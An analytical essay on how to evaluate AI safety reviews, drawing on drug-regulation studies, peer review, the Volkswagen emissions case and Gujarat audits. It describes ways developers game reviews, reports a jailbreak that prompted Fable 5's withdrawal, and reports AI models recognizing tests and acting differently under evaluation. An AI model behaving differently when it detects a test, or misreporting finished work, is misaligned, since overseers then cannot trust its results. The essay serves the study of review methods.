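Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, while the company continues to study whether patients live longer or feel better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed the 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 36 of them (69%) had been subject to a later safety action.

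That is higher than Downing's 32% largely because Mooghali's team also counted ordinary additions to a label's warnings section, which affected 33 of the 52 drugs. Only 6 had a new boxed warning, 4 had a safety communication and 2 left the market for safety reasons. So at most 12 of the 52, or 23%, had the kinds of event that Downing counted, and fewer if any drug had more than one. That is close to the 21.4% for cancer and blood disease treatments in Downing's cohort, a figure reported by Fricker, who writes for the cancer news site ecancer.

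Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, followed 214 drugs for rare diseases and found later safety changes to the labels of 148, also 69%. Only about a quarter of those drugs had accelerated approval. Fan's team counted a wider range of label changes, so the match is partly a coincidence, but the result is still a reason not to blame accelerated approval for the 69%.

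Mooghali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group of cancer drugs approved by the ordinary route in the same years. Without one, an evaluator can't separate the effect of the approval route from the effects of toxic drugs, very ill patients, or doctors who watch new treatments closely.

The results also show that later safety findings depend heavily on how closely a drug is studied after approval. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. New warnings were also more common among drugs that went on to full approval (26 of 33) than among those whose original use was withdrawn (3 of 11). A drug that succeeds stays in use and gets more study, so it can collect more warnings than one that failed.

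A better design pairs each fast-route drug with a similar drug from the ordinary route. *Safety related label changes for new drugs after approval in the US* (Mostaghim et al., 2017) did this for 96 drugs that had used any of the FDA's faster programs. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* gives the result as 0.94 safety label changes per year for those drugs and 0.68 for ordinary approvals, a ratio of about 1.4. This is reasonable evidence that faster programs are associated with more label changes, but the difference is far smaller than the raw 69% might suggest.

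### Studying the 30-day access window

The voluntary US framework for AI gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners receive it. An evaluator with access to the records could study this window much as others have studied the FDA's deadlines, but no one appears to have published such a study yet.

The evaluator would record when the government got access, when it finished its assessment and when the partners got the model. If assessments finished evenly over the 30 days, about 17% would finish in the last five. If 50% did, that would be strong evidence of bunching toward the end of the period. Assessments still incomplete when the partners got access need a separate category, because the agencies have no duty to finish before then.

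The evaluator should next compare later incidents between models with late or incomplete assessments and models with early ones. As with drugs, the main difficulty is that testers will probably take longest over the most dangerous models. The evaluator should at least compare models with similar test scores, safeguards and intended users. A change in the length of the window would help more. If the government cut it to 20 days and the peak moved to day 20, the evaluator would know that the window was driving the timing, and could check whether incidents became more common among comparable models. Launch events and the ends of financial quarters might also act as informal deadlines, as December does for drug regulators.

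The evaluator should calculate incident rates per conversation or completed task, not per year of follow-up. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* similarly proposes safety updates for cancer drugs after a set amount of use instead of a set time.

### How many approvals a comparison needs

The biggest obstacle is the number of models. Suppose 10% of models with early assessments later have a serious incident, compared with 20% of those with late ones. *Power* is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of approvals needed in each group is approximately:

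n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With 10% and 20%:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

The evaluator needs about 200 approvals per group, or 400 in total. If only a quarter of assessments finish late, the total rises to about 600. Rarer failures require many more approvals, with about 2,300 per group needed to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate. CAISI's roughly 40 assessments by May 2026 are far too few for any of these comparisons.

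A small study is likely to miss the difference, and if it does find one, it tends to exaggerate its size. With 20 models in each group, the chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% is only about one in seven. To be significant, the observed gap would have to be at least 22 percentage points, more than twice the real gap.

Testing many comparisons makes a false positive more likely. If an evaluator tests ten unrelated features of the review at the 5% significance level and none of them matters, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one will look significant. The evaluator should therefore name the main comparison before looking at any outcomes.

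### Ways to get more data

Several review bodies could pool their records. The danger is that they differ in how hard they look for incidents. Here is an invented example in which timing makes no difference at either body:

| | Late assessments with an incident | Early assessments with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Body A, which monitors closely | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Body B, which monitors loosely | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
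| Pooled | 13 of 50 (26%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |

Late assessments appear almost twice as risky in the pooled figures only because the body that finds more incidents also finishes more assessments late. The evaluator should compare late and early assessments within each body before combining the differences, count a model only once even if several bodies reviewed it, and treat minor updates to the same model as a single case.

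Near misses, such as a break-in attempt that a filter blocked, are more common than serious incidents. If they affected 20% of models in one group and 40% in the other, about 80 models per group would be enough to detect the difference. But a developer with good monitoring will record more near misses, so the safest developer may look like the worst. An evaluator counting near misses should run the same search on every model's records.

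Including milder outcomes gives a study even more events to count, but it can change what the study measures. Of the 123 events that Downing's team counted, only 3 were withdrawals, so the ratio of 1.90 almost entirely reflects warnings and communications. Mild and severe outcomes can also have different patterns. In Fan and colleagues' cohort, drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval had about twice the overall rate of later label changes, but about eight times the risk of a severe event. Most of those severe events were changes to an existing boxed warning, which a drug without one can't have.

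For AI, the evaluator could compare how often models misbehave, such as by falsely claiming to have finished a task, instead of sorting models by whether they had an incident. If the two groups differed by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much models vary), about 63 models per group would be enough to detect the difference. Examining more conversations from each model makes that model's rate more precise but doesn't add models to the comparison. A rushed review that approves models that make more false claims may be no worse at catching a model that can break into computer networks, so the evaluator should report mild and severe outcomes separately, even when there are too few severe ones to compare.

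## Estimating how often refusals and delays are mistaken

A study of later incidents, however large, covers only the models reviewers approved, so it can't show whether they refused a safe one. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail and lending as examples. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have turned up for trial, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

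### How refusing more improves the visible record

Three hypothetical offices each review 100 submissions, 20 of them unsafe, and every unsafe model they approve causes an incident. Office A has fairly good reviewers. Office B has the same reviewers but refuses a random half of the models they want to approve. Office C uses a stricter threshold.

| Office | Approved | Incidents | Incidents per approval | Safe models refused |
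|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 5% | 4 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 5% | 42 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 41 |

The public sees only the first three columns of figures, where A looks worst. B has half as many incidents as A, even though B's extra refusals are random. B and C each refuse about ten times as many safe models as A, and their specificity is below 50%, compared with 95% for A.

Statisticians have standard corrections for unrepresentative samples, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that these often fail here, even if the record contains everything the decision-makers knew. If reviewers always refuse models with a certain ability, an evaluator has no released models with that ability from which to learn what happens after release. The evaluator has to get the missing outcomes some other way, and each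 way depends on assumptions.

### What became of papers that NeurIPS rejected

One approach is to follow refused items that come out elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence did this for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. Seven years later, they could trace 680. Other conferences and journals had published 427, about a third of all the rejected papers, and the other 253 were online but not formally published. The remaining 584 may have been abandoned, or their titles may have changed too much for the search to find them.

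Many of the 427 papers appeared at respected venues, including 72 at AAAI, another large AI conference. Being accepted elsewhere doesn't make them false refusals, because NeurIPS accepts only a limited number of papers and authors often improve a paper after a rejection. The AAAI papers are a fairer test than most because AAAI's next deadline was six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions, so many authors probably had little time to revise.

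Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether reviewers' quality scores correlated with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero among accepted papers (0.05) and weak but real among the rejected papers they traced (0.22). One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

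That conclusion may be slightly too simple. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Citations also measure influence rather than soundness, and appearing at NeurIPS may itself attract them. Still, the study gives some idea of what the reviewers missed, which the conference's own program could not show.

A refused AI model might come out in another country, or a competitor might release one with similar abilities. If nothing bad happens, that is some evidence that the refusal was unnecessary. The evaluator has to check that the version, safeguards and users are similar, and that someone would have noticed any harm.

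### Agreement between US and European drug regulators

When one regulator refuses a product that another approves, evaluators can use what happens after the approval to help judge whether the refusal was mistaken. Officials from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) compared their agencies' decisions on 107 drug applications from 2014 to 2016. Paquet reports on the legal site JD Supra that the agencies agreed on 91% of initial decisions, and on 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination.

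In most of the early disagreements, the FDA initially turned down a drug that the EMA approved, but later approved it. RAPS reports that two drugs ended up with approval only from the EMA. One was ataluren (Translarna), whose US application PTC withdrew after 12 years.

Citeline's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions* gives two main causes for the disagreements. Sometimes the agencies had the same data but disagreed about whether the drug worked, and sometimes the companies had given them different clinical data. A disagreement means that one agency was wrong only if both had the same data and applied the same standard. A later FDA approval doesn't show which agency was wrong, because the company may have added evidence in the meantime.

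High agreement is also less reassuring than it looks, because both agencies approve most applications and would often agree by chance. They also work together, and EMA suggests that their joint expert groups may contribute to the alignment. They agree much less on which promising drugs deserve extra support during development. *Considering Global Development?* found that they reached the same decision on only 112 of 176 shared requests, or 63.6%. If each agency granted half of the requests they disagreed on, kappa would be about 0.27. The agencies had received different data in only seven of the 58 disagreements that the researchers examined closely.

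Two regulators can approve the same drug and still disagree in their analysis. *FDA first to global follow-on* looked at cancer drugs that the FDA had approved by a fast route and found that 19 of 28 later EMA approvals used the same main trials but differed in at least one part of the analysis.

An evaluator should therefore compare the evidence as well as the verdicts. *New drug submissions in Canada* is a good model. It searched FDA and EMA records for drugs that Canada had refused or that companies had withdrawn there. It then classified the evidence submitted to each regulator as similar, different or impossible to compare, based on details such as the number of trials, their design and the patients enrolled.

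### Strict reviewers, lenient reviewers and cut-offs

A single review body can get some of the same information from differences among its own reviewers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that many organizations assign cases almost at random to people with different standards. A case that a strict reviewer refused might have gone to a lenient one, whose approval would have revealed the outcome.

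Here is an invented example in which two reviewers each get 100 submissions by lot:

| | Approved | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 90 | 9 |
| Strict reviewer | 70 | 4 |

The lenient reviewer approved 20 more models than the strict one and had five more incidents, so the strict reviewer probably refused about 15 safe models that the lenient one would have approved. Neither reviewer would have approved the strict reviewer's other 10 refusals, so their outcomes are unknown. Between about 15 and 25 of the strict reviewer's 30 refusals were therefore mistaken.

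This calculation assumes that people monitor both sets of models equally well and that the strict reviewer would refuse everything the lenient one refuses. The second assumption can easily fail, as it did with the duplicate NeurIPS committees, which each accepted papers the other rejected. The numbers are also small, so chance alone could put the difference in incidents anywhere from zero to about 12.

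If reviewers use a numerical cut-off, the evaluator can compare models approved just below it with models refused just above it. Suppose a body refuses every model with a risk score of 50 or more. It approved 40 models that scored 45 to 49, and two of them (5%) later had a serious incident. It refused 30 models that scored 50 to 54. If risk rises smoothly with the score, about two of those 30 would have had an incident, so about 28 refusals were probably mistaken. The estimate doesn't apply to a model that scored 90, and it fails if applicants adjust their models to score just below 50.

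Reviewers can keep testing a refused AI model in isolation, an option that banks and judges lack with the people they turn down. Independent experts could spend several weeks testing a random sample of refused and approved models without knowing which were which. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a similar approach to predicting patients' neurological recovery. It uses standard measures where the outcome is certain and experts' judgments where treatment decisions have hidden it. The evaluator could also compare the experts' verdicts on approved models with what those models later did, to see how far to trust the experts' verdicts on refused models.

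### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how hard it is to judge even a famous case. Although the action was a withdrawal rather than a refusal, it raises the same question of whether officials stopped something safe.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners |
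| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about a way around Fable's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organizations use Mythos again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable returns worldwide with a new safety filter |

The two products share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past those safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the products, and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The order barred foreign nationals from using either product. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all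 users.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave a different reason from the jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The two reasons may be connected, since a foreign service could use a jailbreak, but the government has not published the technical case for either.

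Anthropic disputed the decision from the start, objecting in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

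This is fairly good evidence that the reported jailbreak added little danger. However, it comes from the company with the most to gain, and it covers only one technique, not everything an attacker might get out of Fable. It also has little bearing on Mythos, which had fewer safeguards and relied on restricting who could use it.

It is tempting to treat the reversal itself as an admission of error, but the government did not restore quite the same thing that it had stopped:

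- The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the decision register, the July version of Fable is a new submission.
- Anthropic made commitments. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.
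- Mythos came back only for a set of US organizations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Officials also knew more by then, having spent two weeks examining the jailbreak with Anthropic and Amazon. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Lutnick had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" before the partial release of Mythos. A short pause to investigate an alarming report can be reasonable even if the reported problem turns out to be minor.

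Both sides also had political reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that hostility from the administration could have disrupted Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, so the company might have accepted new conditions even if the original release was safe. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked it to lift the controls, so it might have lifted them even if the release was unsafe.

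Someone close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it. If so, officials reached opposite conclusions about the same model within days, and one of those decisions was wrong by any fixed standard. No such standard was public, and in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evaluations behind the action, the criteria for reversing it, and a comparison with other models.

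On the public evidence, stopping Fable looks more likely to have been a mistake than not, while too little is known about Mythos to judge. Independent testers could check the Fable decision directly by applying the jailbreak to the June 9 version and comparing its results on a fixed set of hacking tasks with those of models that were already public. If Fable did no better, the jailbreak did not justify withdrawing it. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily people can find them. Officials could use a similar scale in future, provided they set the cut-off before the next jailbreak is reported.

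### The limited release of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a simpler case because the restriction came before the public launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the broad release came on July 9, 13 days after the limited one. In between, CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. If the official record follows that account, it may contain no decision, and nobody will count the delay. An evaluator should still record the case as a restricted approval.

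The public record does not show whether those tests found anything. The restriction was probably unnecessary if they found no problem and OpenAI changed nothing, but it may have been right if they led to a fix.

Limited release can also help reviewers study borderline cases, because it produces outcomes that a refusal would hide. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the preview as a test of whether the safeguards constrain misuse and whether legitimate users can still do their work. The preview was much better suited to testing the second, because trusted partners will quickly notice if the model refuses ordinary requests but are the people least likely to attack anyone. An uneventful preview therefore reveals little about how the public will behave. Adding a small, closely monitored random sample of ordinary customers would make the results more informative.

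### Counting the cost of a delay

A mistaken delay can do real harm even though it leaves no incident behind. A simple estimate is:

cost of delay = days of delay × daily benefit compared with the best available alternative

The comparison matters because people rarely have to do without AI altogether. Anthropic's other models stayed online while Fable was unavailable, so Fable's users lost only the difference between it and the next best model.

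Computer security is the most obvious example. OpenAI objected that restricting GPT-5.6 kept it from cyber defenders, among others, but did not estimate the loss, which an evaluator could try to do. If a new model would help defenders fix 200 more flaws, a 13-day delay leaves each one open for 13 more days, a total of 2,600 flaw-days. If attackers exploit each open flaw on average one day in 10,000, the delay causes about 0.26 extra break-ins on average. The evaluator should exclude defenders who had early access, and separately count any attacks the delay prevented by keeping the model from criminals.

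When a review delays a medical use of a model, some benefits arrive late and others are lost for good. A 13-day delay to one tool in a two-year research project postpones the result by at most 13 days. But if a hospital would have used the model to catch three more urgent cases a day, it misses 39 cases during the delay, and some of those patients can't wait.

The evaluator should also separate necessary delay from avoidable delay. If essential tests take five days and the submission then sits in a queue for eight, only the eight-day wait is a mistake. Some harms also continue after the delay ends. Fable's new filter wrongly flags more harmless coding requests than the old one, so if the withdrawal was unnecessary, that mistake still affects its users.

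### Random approval

The most direct way to measure false refusals is to approve some refused submissions at random. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) connects selective labels to *bandit problems*. In these problems, a decision-maker sees only the result of the option they choose, so they sometimes have to try an uncertain one to learn about it. A bank can learn this way by lending to a few applicants it would normally turn down.

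Suppose reviewers refuse 50 minor updates because the updated models sometimes give sloppy answers. The evaluator picks 10 at random and releases them, and 7 cause no trouble. By this estimate, about 35 of the 50 refusals were mistaken, although with only 10 trials the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The downside is that the company releases three sloppy models, but it can withdraw them.

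The same experiment would be indefensible for models that might help someone build a biological weapon. If each model had a 3% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, releasing 10 would create a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.97^10). The victims would not have agreed to take part, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the harm. Random approval is acceptable only if the worst plausible outcome is minor and reversible. The evaluator should judge this by the severity of the danger rather than the reviewers' estimate of its probability, because the experiment is partly a test of that estimate. For severe dangers, the evaluator can instead use the lottery to select refused models for a second full review, with each model released only if that review finds it safe.

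## Detecting when applicants pass without becoming safer

Applicants usually know a review is coming and roughly what it will involve, so they can prepare for it. *Gaming* is any action by an applicant that improves the chance of approval without making the release safer. If reviewers always test for hacking with the same 500 requests, Model K's developer could build a filter that blocks hacking requests in general, or one that blocks only those 500. Model K would pass with either filter but would be safer only with the first.

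Gaming can also make the other measurements misleading. An evaluator who plants faults doesn't usually train the faulty models to pass, so a review that stops 75% of planted faults may stop a far smaller share of the faults in models from applicants determined to pass.

### Where applicants can game a review

| Step | What the applicant does | Trace | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a version | Builds many versions and submits the one that scores best | Training records show versions missing from the submission | Ask for every version's results, and retest the chosen one |
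| Reporting results | Runs a noisy test many times and reports the best run | Computing logs show more runs than the report | Fix the number of runs in advance, and repeat the test |
| Training | Trains the model towards known tests | Scores are high on known tests and lower on new ones | Write fresh tests for the same danger |
| Updating | Splits a large change into updates too small to need review | Many updates fall just below the review threshold | Compare each update with the last version reviewed in full |
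| Choosing a reviewer | Picks a lenient evaluator | Applicants switch evaluators after bad results | Assign evaluators at random, and recheck some of their work |
| Releasing | Ships something other than the reviewed version | Version numbers, settings or behavior don't match | Retest the product that customers receive |

A company can avoid review by splitting a large update into small ones. Suppose it must seek a new review whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by five points or more. Six updates of four points each would raise the score by 24 points without any review. If reviewers instead compare each update with the last version they reviewed in full, the second update triggers a review because the score has risen by eight points. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically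 once a key assumption behind them stops being true. Frequent small updates are weak evidence of gaming because they are normal in software, but a long run of updates worth exactly four points each would be much stronger evidence.

### Reporting the best of many runs

Test results vary because a model doesn't give the same answers every time. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing one run of a noisy test. If the company runs the test five times, independently, and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is:

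1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 67%

The test's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 33%, although neither the model nor the test has changed.

Repeating a test is good practice if reviewers see all the results. If a safe model passes each run 90% of the time, the rules compare like this:

| Rule for passing | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 90% |
| Best of five runs | 67% | over 99.9% |
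| At least three of five runs | 6% | 99% |

In both columns, requiring three passes out of five is better than a single run. The improvement depends on the runs being independent, so it won't help with a flaw in the test that affects every run the same way.

A company can end up reporting its best run without meaning to deceive anyone. Engineers who see a failure may suspect a bug, change something trivial and rerun the test until the model passes. Whether or not the selection is deliberate, the company should state the number of runs in advance, and reviewers should check that number against the computing logs.

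Reviewers can also repeat the test themselves, and an unsafe model that passed on its best run would fail a single repeat 80% of the time. But some models from honest applicants will fail too. If 20 of 100 submitted models are unsafe and every applicant runs the test once, about 76 models pass, and about 86% of those pass a repeat. If every applicant instead reports the best of five runs, about 93 pass, and 80% of those pass a repeat. These repeat rates are so close that an evaluator would have trouble telling honest applicants from dishonest ones without the logs.

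### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented AI case comes from a quality ranking, not a safety review. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few developers test many private versions of their models at once without publishing all the results. The paper counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

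To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce this gap, but a developer who could hide the lower score would still gain four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

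In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the site's operator, rejected the claim that private testing can add 100 points or more, arguing that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. The simulation results in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are also inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

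A rough calculation supports the operator's position on the effect of luck alone. With a 20-point margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, and four times as many votes would halve that excess. Any larger gain must come from real differences between the versions, and finding the best version is a legitimate reason to test. The operator also emphasized that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases.

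The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this reply, because a developer can still submit dozens of models, release the top scorer and keep the other scores hidden. For a safety review, this objection is stronger than the one about luck. If 26 of a company's 27 versions failed a test for hidden sabotage, reviewers should be much more suspicious of the one that passed than if all 27 had passed.

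Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit private variants, for example to three per developer at a time. Some of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the rules. A safety reviewer could still adopt both ideas. The decision register would then list every version the company tested, with its results.

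Earlier versions can also matter in their own right. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the fact that the models involved had not been released at the time of the break-in supports it.

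### Known tests and fresh tests

Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training towards a test. They trained three versions of a small model, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On a test made of Arena questions, the model's win rate against a rival model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the most. Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Someone who saw only the first test would think the model had improved greatly.

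A reviewer can look for the same pattern by writing fresh questions about the same danger. A lower score on the fresh questions isn't enough, because they may simply be harder. The evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty by giving both tests to older models that could not have trained on either:

| Safe answers | Known test | Fresh test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
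| Older models, on average | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

In this invented example, difficulty accounts for about 4 of Model K's 18 points, and the other 14 may come from training towards the known test.

Fresh questions also have to differ in substance from earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions users asked on Chatbot Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. A developer who had seen the December questions would have had an advantage in January, even though nobody had leaked a test.

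### Volkswagen and the released version

For years, Volkswagen passed emissions tests with diesel cars that polluted far more on the road. In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars met the limit in the laboratory.

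Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but California's regulator tested some of the repaired ones in 2015 and still found excessive emissions. The company admitted the deception that September, after US regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The cars' software detected the official test and ran the emissions controls fully only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

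The researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring the same pollutant as the official test under different conditions. Repeating the official test would not have worked, because the cars really did pass it. Someone evaluating an AI review could similarly buy access to the released product as an ordinary customer and run new tests on both it and a stored copy of the reviewed version. If the reviewed version failed 2 of 200 requests and the released one failed 12, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

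A milder mismatch occurred on Chatbot Arena in April 2025. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customized for conversation, which reached second place. The publicly downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site added it soon afterwards. Singh and colleagues point out that the site did not guarantee that a listed model matched the public one.

Many mismatches have innocent causes, since companies often keep training a model while outsiders test it. METR (2026) published its pre-release findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but its observations dated from September 23 and concerned a snapshot that another METR report calls "Model 3 Early". METR disclosed the date and the snapshot, so readers can ask what changed in the nearly seven weeks before publication. Without a list of those changes or a retest, nobody outside the company can tell whether the findings still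 apply.

### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on lenient reviewers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors and each plant chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants.

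Plants in the control group kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for particulates, a type of air pollution, were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When independent teams measured the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and many were above the limit. About 29% of audit readings under the old system wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from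 replacing bad auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the trial can't show which change mattered most. An AI review body that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller benefit. Random assignment is also harder with AI, because few evaluators have the necessary skills and a biology specialist can't stand in for a hacking specialist. Rechecking is easier to copy. A second team can rerun a random sample of the first team's tests, although judgements are harder to re-measure than chimney smoke.

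Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to keep companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. To detect such shopping, an evaluator needs a record of every auditor the company approached, including those it dropped before signing a contract.

The Gujarat readings also show *bunching*, an unusual number of results just on the right side of a pass mark. In a hypothetical AI review, models must refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests to pass. Five submissions score 88% or 89%, and 22 score 90% or 91%. If scores were spread evenly around the mark, 22 or more of these 27 submissions would pass less than once in 1,000 times.

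Bunching alone doesn't show that the scores are false. Companies may keep improving a model until it reaches 90% and then submit it, which is what the reviewers want. In Gujarat, independent measurements resolved this question. For AI, the evaluator could give the 22 models a new test of equal difficulty. If their average stays near 90%, the improvement is probably real, but if it drops to 80%, the known test has become a poor measure of safety.

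### When the model recognizes the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone at the company intending it. In one evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in a test in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In June, Chow reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to nearly the US level within months (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, 2026).

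A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to capturing changes in behavior, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit conversations, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the tests made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

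A pass is evidence of safety only if the model would behave similarly in real use. Suppose 10% of submissions are unsafe, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 2.4%. Now suppose that unsafe models recognize the test half the time and always pass when they do. Their pass rate rises to 60%, and a model that passes has a 6.9% chance of being unsafe. Best-of-five reporting weakens the evidence from a pass about as much, but test recognition can do so even when the company follows every rule.

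Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction. A model's beliefs about a test's purpose therefore seem to matter more than its knowledge that it is being tested.

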